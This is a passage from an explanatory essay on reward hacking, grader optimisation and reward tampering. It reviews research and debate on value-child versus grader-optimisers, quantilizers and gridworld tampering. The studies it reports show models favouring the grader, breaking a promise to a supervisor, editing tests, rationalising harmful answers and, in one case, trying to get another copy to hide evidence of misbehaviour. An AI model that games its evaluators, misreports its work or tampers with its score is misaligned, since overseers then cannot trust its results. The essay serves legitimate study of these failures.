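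Shah imagines an almost-value-child, who values challenging work, so he enrols in ever harder courses and his grades get worse. A developer who wants a system to value diamonds could get a similar result. She might reward it for showing her a picture of diamonds because she thinks they are real, and so teach it to value pictures. Or she might reward it for thinking about how to make pretty, transparent rocks. Those thoughts lead to diamonds at first, but years later the system fills the universe with quartz.

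Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect. He uses "value" to mean something that influences decisions when certain situations trigger it. If a system lost its habit of adding diamonds to a plan whenever that was easy, it would make fewer diamonds in those situations but wouldn't start working against them. People love their mothers for decades without an exactly correct definition of love. A grader's errors matter more, because if it badly overrates a single plan, the actor will try to find that plan.

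Shah replies that he is worried about wrong values rather than missing ones, since a system that values pictures of diamonds will use all its intelligence to get them. He adds that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the actor can't exploit its remaining errors. This part of the dispute depends on whether a very capable system would pursue a single function or keep a loose collection of habits and concerns. If it would pursue a single function, the results of Cross and colleagues also apply to value-child, and one wrong rating may be enough to cause disaster. If it would keep a loose collection, Turner's tolerance for imperfect values is easier to defend.

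Shah also doubts that the non-adversarial principle favours value-child. An actor that wants high marks isn't working against itself, since a plan that fools the grader gives it what it wants. The conflict is between the actor and the people who built it. People would be in much the same conflict with a system that valued diamonds, because they would be trying to make its values match theirs while it searched for plans its own values favoured. Suppose the system finds a process that saves energy but leaves impurities in the stones. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, and its search for efficiency will keep turning up doubtful cases.

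A participant in the discussion who sided with Turner argued that a system that wants diamonds will try to avoid mistakes about what counts as a diamond, whereas the actor wants the grader to make mistakes. Even if people could read the actor's thoughts and block every trick, their safety would depend on a restraint that the actor had no wish to keep. The participant argued that someone who could read thoughts that well should use the skill to give the system the right values.

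Shah answered that people often don't know what the right values are. A designer may be unsure, for example, whether she would prefer diamonds or sapphires. A grader can give its highest mark to a plan that helps her decide, but she has to decide before she can instil a value. The two eventually agreed that neither design was obviously better, though Shah said he would choose the grader if he had to pick one.

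### Whether graders can keep up

A designer could try to improve the grader along with the actor, so that the actor could never exploit it. This seems promising because judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, but Turner argues that this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it. He suspects that a grader as intelligent as a person couldn't withstand an equally intelligent actor, and he sees no reason why making both smarter would help.

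Shah thinks Turner underestimates how much information a good grader would have. The actor could easily trick a grader that saw only a finished plan to make a certain DNA sequence and release it into a pond. But a good grader could also examine all the reasoning behind the plan, and even the actor's whole training history. It would reject plans that made the actor much smarter without improving the grader, and approve plans to make the grader wiser.

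Turner sees another weakness in graders that assess each plan separately. For example, a simulated person might be asked to score the kindness of a plan to help at a soup kitchen. She can't see what scores she would give other plans, so she doesn't know whether this one deserves 20 or 0.1. An actor that can compare all her answers will choose whichever plan she happened to score most generously.

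Turner doesn't think limiting the search solves the problem either. An actor that accepts any plan above a threshold might choose one that involves building a dangerous superintelligence. A quantilizer needs a pool of candidates in which most of the top plans are good, and he doubts designers would know how to find one. Shah similarly argues that value-child isn't safe just because it considers only two or three plans, since it matters how it came up with them.

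One possible advantage of value-child is that his teachers need reliable grades only while training him, whereas an actor's grader has to stay reliable for every plan the actor ever considers. Shah gives two reasons to doubt this. A system with good values could still ruin them as it became smarter, much as some people would probably harm themselves if they could edit their own brains. And a grader that mistakes pictures for diamonds during training can instil the wrong value before deployment. Turner would accept some mistakes in training because the grades needn't match the values they help form. Experiments could help answer how many mistakes training can tolerate.

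### Do trained models aim at their graders?

A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will act the same way as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

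They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that OpenAI's grader preferred one way of writing a list in Python and that users preferred another. The other copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each copy used the first style:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when users prefer it)

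The logit of a rate *p* is log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Using logits keeps effects visible when rates are near 0% or 100%. A positive gap means that the model's answers favor the grader. The documents had to describe a conflict because, in early trials, models that read about only one party's preference tended to answer as if others shared it.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

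They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The invented documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting honesty and the other wanting the task done. The model broke its promise at these rates:

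| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher under the first belief than under the second, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents.

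Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to edit the tests for their code. The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These results count against relying on Turner's prediction that trained agents probably won't end up mainly optimising their reward. They also give Shah a real example of instilled values going wrong, because OpenAI used the grader only to shape the model in training and still got a model that would break a promise to satisfy it. But they support Turner's warning about systems that aim for high evaluations. An engineer who asked the late checkpoint to speed up her slow script could trust its promise not to touch the benchmark only if the model thought the grader rewarded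 honesty.

The experiment doesn't show that o3 had made evaluations its aim. Writing code in a grader's preferred style is very different from searching for plans that fool it. The definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of a trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and that the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Models can also recognise this kind of test. When researchers put a similar conflict directly in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code users wanted.

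Some evidence doesn't depend on implanted beliefs. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's reports on its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This last result is the most worrying for Turner's hope of using a grader only as a tool. It suggests that thinking about the grader helped the model score well, and training strengthens whatever raises the score.

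### Whether good values survive training

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite November 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misaligned more generally. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment likewise rose clearly when models began to reward hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

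The increase was smaller when prompts during training presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and models trained with these prompts scored about as well as those that never hacked. This fits Turner's view that a reward doesn't determine what a system comes to value, since rewarding much the same behaviour had different effects depending on the prompt. But *Shallow Beliefs* also tested training the model beforehand on documents with the same message. The model came to express this belief, even under hostile questioning, but the belief didn't prevent it from becoming misaligned. If developers can implant a belief that holds up under questioning but doesn't have the intended effect, Shah has good reason to worry about how they would instil a value. However, these results don't show that the models were aiming at a grader, since they may only have become more willing to break rules.

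A more direct test of value-child would give a model good values first and then reward it for violating them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They used invented documents, worked examples and reinforcement learning to teach it a constitution of five rules, which included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. The constitution also contained arbitrary preferences for certain cheeses and for America, so they could check whether the model had absorbed it. By the end, the model nearly always chose the listed cheeses.

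The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. In 60 steps, the share of these requests that the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to rose from 8% to 82%. The models with the constitution reached 60% by then, and by step 120 they had almost caught up with the original. Rewarding them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the rise further, but they still reached 65%. A model taught the constitution without the rule against harm was about as resistant to this training as the others, so the modest protection didn't come from that rule.

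This kind of training had a similar result on programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. It raised the original model's cheating rate from 3% to 38%, and the models with the constitution learned to cheat too. The models with the constitution kept some of the effect of their earlier training, since they still cheated less than the original on simple written tasks unlike those used in training.

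For the models with the constitution, 92% of harmful answers came after an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. For the original model, the figure was 34%. Monitors also caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with the constitution. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training of this kind may have contributed to real incidents, such as one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope.

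This is evidence for Shah's side, though it isn't a test of value-child as Turner imagined him. Value-child foresees what might weaken his values and avoids it, but a model in training can't avoid the next batch of rewards. The model was also small, and its constitution may have been little more than a set of habits. Still, the experiment casts doubt on whether developers could instil good values once and then train freely with a flawed grader. Turner's approach would require them to monitor what the model learns from each reward throughout training.

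They would also have to notice when the values had gone wrong. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release hadn't led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it says the most concerning behaviours remain hard to identify before release. Training may not expose the problem either. A model that seeks reward and correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same marks as one that shares its developers' aims, so Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more varied training tasks may not remove reward-seeking.

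## Which fails first under pressure, a written test or a judge

Training favours behaviour that earns high scores, whether or not the model adopts high scores as a goal, so the optimiser's curse applies even when the scorer is unbiased. Suppose a system drafts 100 versions of the slow script and an engineer rates each one. The drafts' true values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and her errors independently follow the same distribution. Her ratings are right on average, but the top-rated draft is usually overrated as well as better than average. Its rating will be about 3.5, and its true value only about 1.8.

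Adding value and error gives ratings with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a rule for how much of a high score is real. When value and error both average 0, it comes to this:

expected true value = score × Var(value) ÷ (Var(value) + Var(error))

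Var is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The engineer's two variances are equal, so half of the winning score is real. The table shows what happens with more drafts, and with an engineer whose errors are typically twice as large:

| Drafts | Top rating | True value of that draft | Top rating, errors doubled | True value, errors doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
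| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

The worse engineer's top-rated draft has a higher rating than the better engineer's but is a worse draft, so a high score can be a sign of a bad scorer. But the true value of the chosen draft still rises with the number of drafts. Errors like these waste some of the selection effort, but selecting harder never makes the result worse. Over-optimisation does real damage only when the errors are of another kind.

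### Errors with heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the engineer's error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*², for any *x* above 1, while true value stays normal. With the old errors, a rating of 10 would almost never occur, but it would indicate a true value of 5. With the new ones, it indicates about 0.3, and a rating of 100 indicates about 0.03. The higher the rating, the more likely it is that it came from an error.

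*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting candidates by a score that equals true value plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the expected true value of accepted candidates approaches the average for all candidates as the acceptance threshold rises, so the benefit of selection disappears. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of accepted candidates grows without limit instead.

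The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. When errors have heavy tails, a model can raise its score while barely increasing this penalty. In the example, errors above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. A model that produces them in 1% of responses raises its average score by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, it gains as much, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015. The average score can be made arbitrarily high while the penalty shrinks towards zero.

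Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both seemed to have light tails. They sampled tens of thousands of responses and also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A model that used the best string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 points, which is very little for a KL divergence of more than 13. They still think future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in the real world. Their reassuring result for light tails also assumes that errors are independent of true value, which they doubt.

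A bounded score prevents this failure, and unit tests and rubrics both have one, since nothing can score higher than full marks. But an honest pass and a false one get the same score. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 passes by exploiting a flaw. If the model solves a task honestly one time in ten, about 1% of passes are exploits, but if it solves a harder task honestly only one time in 10,000, about 91% are. On the harder task, training mostly rewards the exploit, whether a test or a judge decides what passes.

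### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how far developers could optimise a language model against a reward model before quality fell. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

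They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-*n* draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, like the engineer with her drafts. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. For both, they measured the distance *d* from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

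reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × log *d*)

Here *α* represents the gain from optimisation and *β* the loss from over-optimisation, and both depend on the proxy's size and training data. In the best-of-*n* formula, quality peaks at *d* = *α* ÷ 2*β* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*, so *d* grows very slowly. With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.2 for *β*, quality would peak at about 1,400 candidates and return to its starting level at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

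Larger proxies and more data led to better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings. They added that the simple model of independent normal errors can't explain their curves, because it predicts that true quality always rises with the proxy score, whereas they saw it fall.

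*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Longer answers are known to win such comparisons often, but correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

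Both studies had to use a model in place of human judgment, so their curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's. The studies also used reward models that output a single number, which some developers have since replaced with language models that reason about a rubric.

### Weak and strong judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether this newer kind of judge holds up better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. One language model marked each answer against a rubric and supplied the reward. A panel of three frontier models marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect the training.

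The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria before training. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on about 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at which criteria the training judge had newly marked as met, and calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

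If an answer earns 20 points of new credit and all three panel members reject criteria worth 8 of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's marks levelled off. By the end, the panel disagreed with most of the new credit the model was earning. The rise in this share is stronger evidence than its level, because some criteria pass or fail by chance from one check to the next. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450,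 while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three groups of similar size: the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated something the answer merely implied as if it were stated, or gave credit for loosely related material. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge of the same type therefore seems to make fewer of these mistakes without eliminating them.

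Improving the judge also exposed a fault in the rubrics. In medicine, the panel preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false.

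The weak judge failed first, and once a better judge replaced it, the written list failed. Mahmoud and colleagues call their explanation plausible rather than proven, and they ran each combination only once. But the second failure is a familiar one for written objectives. It's easy to list the facts a good answer should mention and very hard to list every way an answer can be bloated or misleading.

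### Which loopholes a model finds

A judge's flaw is harmless in training if the model never stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this observation into a prediction. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that use the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

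With 256 responses per step, an exploit that the model uses in 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 0.8 accepted responses per step. An exploit used in 4% of responses and accepted 30% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. The second should take over first, although the first would look more serious in an audit of the judge alone.

The researchers tested this by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. Its only reward came from a language model judge, which compared each answer with the correct one. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of empty response that such judges sometimes accept, including bare symbols and unsupported claims to be correct. The model almost never produced these by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers first mixed them into its fine-tuning data at different rates.

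In 24 of the 36 main runs, four judges each supervised three runs on hard problems and three on easy ones. Three other judges supervised nine runs on hard problems, and the remaining three runs were controls with no planted exploits. A model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest rate of use in only two.

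All 12 cases involved hard problems. Under GRPO, a successful exploit doesn't stand out on easy problems because most responses earn a reward. On hard problems, it may be the only success in its group of eight, and it counted for about 2.6 times as much.

A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it could be exploited. One judge scored 0.979 on the accuracy measure, and the model it came from scored 0.933. Yet the model in training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate judge in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted empty answers more often. Ordinary accuracy tests contain few empty answers, so they can miss this flaw.

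The experiment is better evidence about the order in which models find exploits than about how often they find them. Models found none in the control runs, and in the main runs planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues repeated the test with only two exploits, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and again correctly predicted which one would appear first in all six runs. Larger models could invent exploits that nobody had listed.

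Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, controlled the judge instead of the model. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a known bias to an ordinary judge:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the favoured feature, otherwise 0)

The researchers recorded the reward and the judge's opinion of quality separately, so they could see when the two diverged. The favoured feature was the use of certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each of the four on two sets of tasks, instruction-following and medical questions. A small model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

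The model took longer to find a bias when the favoured feature tended to appear in bad answers, and it took longest to find the bias towards self-praise on both sets of tasks. When good answers often had the feature, ordinary training made it more common, and the bonus then drove further increases. Exploits spread more slowly when they were harder to produce. When asked directly, the model could use the favoured words every time but managed the favoured format only 66% of the time, and the format spread most slowly. Six cases are too few to establish a law, but they are consistent with the idea of exposure, that a model first finds what it already tends to do.

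### How models game written tests

To exploit a written test, a model also has to produce an exploit that the test accepts. Lyu and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments with coding tests that support this. In CATCH, which used tests with deliberate loopholes, the onset of cheating depended on how often the model cheated initially and how hard it was to earn reward honestly. In Countdown-Code, a model cheated during reinforcement learning after earlier training in which only about 1% of examples showed cheating.

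More capable models find loopholes that nobody planted. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On its standard set-up, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In one case the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted code that described the expected answer.

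The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none stated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest of three estimates roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considers none of them robust. The middle estimate is so vague because it leaves out the cheating attempts, which removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits it for work it didn't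 do.

The tests ran as written, but a pass didn't show whether the model had followed the rules, so someone had to judge each attempt. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't depend on the model alone. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

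### Combining the two

Some scoring systems use rules wherever possible and a judge for the rest. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark where AI agents handle email, calendars and shopping on a simulated phone. People first write down the actions that would complete each task. A program then checks whether the agent took those actions, in a permissible order and on time. It checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, by rule, and uses a language model to judge only the flexible parts, such as what the reply says.

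On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those the combined system passed were genuine successes, compared with 53% when a language model judged everything. That is a large advantage for rules on a task where people can write down the right actions in advance, but the attempts came from agents that hadn't trained against the system. When Froger and colleagues used an early version as a reward, an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge and earned a pass without saying anything meaningful. This happened in search tasks, where the only required action is a message to the user, so the score depends heavily on the judge. Adding a check on the message's style stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking in later experiments.

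### Comparing the failures

None of these experiments applied the same pressure to a test and a judge on the same task, so any ranking is indirect. But the two tend to make different errors. A test usually fails because its author didn't think of something, and an answer that exploits the gap gets full marks every time. A judge can catch a problem no one foresaw, but it also accepts answers that merely resemble good ones, and this weakness affects many tasks at once. Fluent answers can mislead human judges in a similar way. The medical answers showed that rubrics have both weaknesses.

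Cheating on a test is often easier to recognise than exploiting a judge, because a reviewer can read the code and confirm a suspicion with a second, private test. When a system exploits a judge, there may be no single answer that looks wrong. Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of detector on training records. A monitor that examined steps one at a time missed the exploit in three of six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. AI agents that could compare early answers with late ones found the exploit in all six, though some agents' estimates of when it began were off by hundreds of steps. The most accurate agent was off by an average of 20 steps.

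Cheating on tests may also become harder to detect. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly overtly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If later models appear to cheat much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to hide their cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

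Repairs to a test are precise. After *CUDA-L1* corrected its timer, putting work on extra streams no longer helped. The effort goes into finding the faults, and the audits of SWE-bench needed teams of engineers. Repairing a judge one flaw at a time may achieve less. Lyu and colleagues reran four of their experiments with a rule that rejected one exploit. In two, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most readily, but the model used a different one, as it had before the rule. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that had taken over first, and another took over only 10 and 20 steps later. The style check in Gaia2 worked better, perhaps because it covered a whole class of messages. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one also covers many flaws at once, but each answer then costs more to mark.

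On this evidence, a cheap judge fails first in open-ended work, and this is easy to miss because the reward keeps rising. Without the panel, the runs with GPT-4o-mini would have looked like a success. A well-made test lasts longer for work that a rule can describe, but a capable model can find a case it doesn't cover. Developers would do best to check by rule whatever they can state exactly, use a strong judge for the rest, and keep a second evaluator that has no part in training.

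### Optimising less hard

A designer can also limit the errors that selection finds by selecting less, most simply by stopping training early. But she has to know when to stop, and she can't learn that from the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the model answer with the rubric in view, then measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without it. As the model learns what the rubric really asks for, its answers with and without the rubric should become more alike. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest marks. Stopping at the signal's peak would have avoided the decline on HealthBench, but the model would still have scored lower than the one trained with the strong judge (0.293 against 0.316).

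A quantilizer limits selection by design. The designer chooses a distribution of actions that she trusts, such as the changes careful engineers would make to the script, and a fraction *q*. The system ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, with the probabilities that the trusted distribution gives them. This supports a guarantee that doesn't depend on the score:

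expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

A quantilizer drops every action outside the top-scoring fraction *q* and makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, which proves that no harm can become more than 1/*q* times as likely. If the engineers' changes corrupt customers' data once in a million times, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% does so at most once in 10,000, even if the score ranks the corrupting changes first.

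Best-of-100 has the same guarantee as long as the candidates come from the trusted distribution, because no action can win more often than it appears among the 100. Both methods are still useful. With the bell curves from the start of this section, a random pick from the top 10% is worth about 1.2 on average, and one from the top 1% is worth about 1.9.

However, the guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. If the engineers cause a disaster once in 1,000 changes, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% might cause one in 10 changes. A larger *q* is safer but makes the system behave more like the engineers. If only one change in a billion would solve a problem, a system that picks from their top 1% will almost never find it, so it can't do much that they can't.

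The bound also grows quickly over a series of decisions. A system that applies *q* = 10% separately to each of ten steps could make a harmful sequence up to 10 billion times as likely. It could instead apply the method once to whole policies, which specify what to do in every situation. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, and SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximise, points out that searching even a reasonable fraction of them soon becomes impractical.

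Kwa and colleagues note that their result could apply to a system that picks at random among all actions scoring above a threshold. When errors have heavy tails and the threshold is very high, these actions are no better on average than the rest. A quantilizer with a tiny *q* would be in the same position. Its guarantee would still limit the harm, but the quantilizer would take on more risk for no gain.

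SatisfIA's own designs do not maximise. An aspiration-based agent aims to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target. An agent asked for at least the target could still maximise. In SatisfIA's example, an agent shopping for apples can walk, which always gets it to the market, or take public transport, which gets it there in time only two times out of three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

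Suppose the target is four apples on average, and apples come in packs of three. The agent could walk and buy one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs otherwise. It could also take public transport and buy two packs whenever it arrives, so that it comes home with either six apples or none. Both plans average four, so the agent can choose between them by other criteria, such as avoiding extreme results. A maximiser would have to walk and buy two packs, because only that plan gets the most apples on average.

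Requiring an agent to meet a target only on average is a poor safeguard. SatisfIA describes an agent that must restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could meet this target on average by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's algorithm avoids such extremes by choosing at each step between one action expected to fall a little short of the target and another expected to overshoot it. It then adjusts the target for the next step. SatisfIA proves that this meets the overall target whenever any plan could, as long as the agent predicts the results of its actions correctly.

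The proof covers simple models with a finite number of states, and the extra safety criteria are still experimental. SatisfIA also requires designers to program the decision rule directly and keep it separate from the agent's knowledge of the world. This rules out an agent built as a single large neural network, so developers couldn't simply add the method to a language model. A modest target doesn't correct a faulty measure. A system that only has to average 0.8 on a medical rubric can still reach that score by writing long answers full of doubtful claims.

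## Whether the system will interfere with its goal or its evaluator

Making an agent optimise less hard doesn't stop it from tampering with the process that produces its score. An agent that only has to average 0.8 on a rubric could do so by editing the file that stores its marks. Most of the exploits in the previous section gamed a score without altering its source. Whether an agent has a reason to tamper depends on how it uses the score when it plans.

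*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with a distinction from Daniel Dewey. One kind of agent picks the plan that it predicts will bring it the most reward. The other kind, which Dewey called an observation-utility maximiser, predicts each plan's outcome and scores that outcome with its current utility function.

Suppose an agent can earn 10 points by speeding up the slow script, or install a new scoring program that always reports 1,000:

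| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Score from its present function |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the script | 10 | 10 |
| Replace the scoring program | 1,000 | 0 |

The agent that predicts its reward will replace the program. The observation-utility agent gains nothing by replacing it, because its current utility function scores the script's speed, which the new program doesn't change.

Demski and Garrabrant find this attractive because other defences become a contest between the designer and the agent. If the designer rewards the agent by pressing a button, the agent can get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what she wants. It might behave well throughout training and seize the button afterwards. She could hide the button in a sealed box inside the agent, and the box could punish any attempt to modify it, but an agent that understood its situation would still have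 a reason to take control of the box. If the agent instead runs the expected outcome of each plan through the box before acting, the box gives a low score to the plan to hack it, so the agent has no reason to attack it.

Someone still has to supply the right function. Dewey's agent can learn it over time, but if the agent treated it as an unknown box and tried to predict its output, the original problem would return. People have to specify which functions are possible and what counts as evidence for each. If the evidence is what people want, the agent also has to recognise people reliably. Even then, it might change what they want. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want only more of the drug. An agent that aims to satisfy people could hand it out because that would make them easier to satisfy. The two researchers are looking for "stable pointers to value", which would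 refer to people's values without giving the agent a reason to alter them.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare several designs in a small game. An agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives:

reward = *θ*ᵈ × diamonds in the goal area + *θ*ʳ × rocks in the goal area

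The designers want diamonds, so *θ*ᵈ should be 1 and *θ*ʳ should be −1. By mistake, the game starts with a function that rewards rocks instead. Each number has its own tile on the grid, and the agent can switch the number between 1 and −1 by stepping on that tile. A user stands on another tile and sets both numbers correctly whenever the agent passes.

A standard learner makes both numbers 1 and collects everything. If it brings in one rock and one diamond, it receives 2 points per step, although the intended reward is 0.

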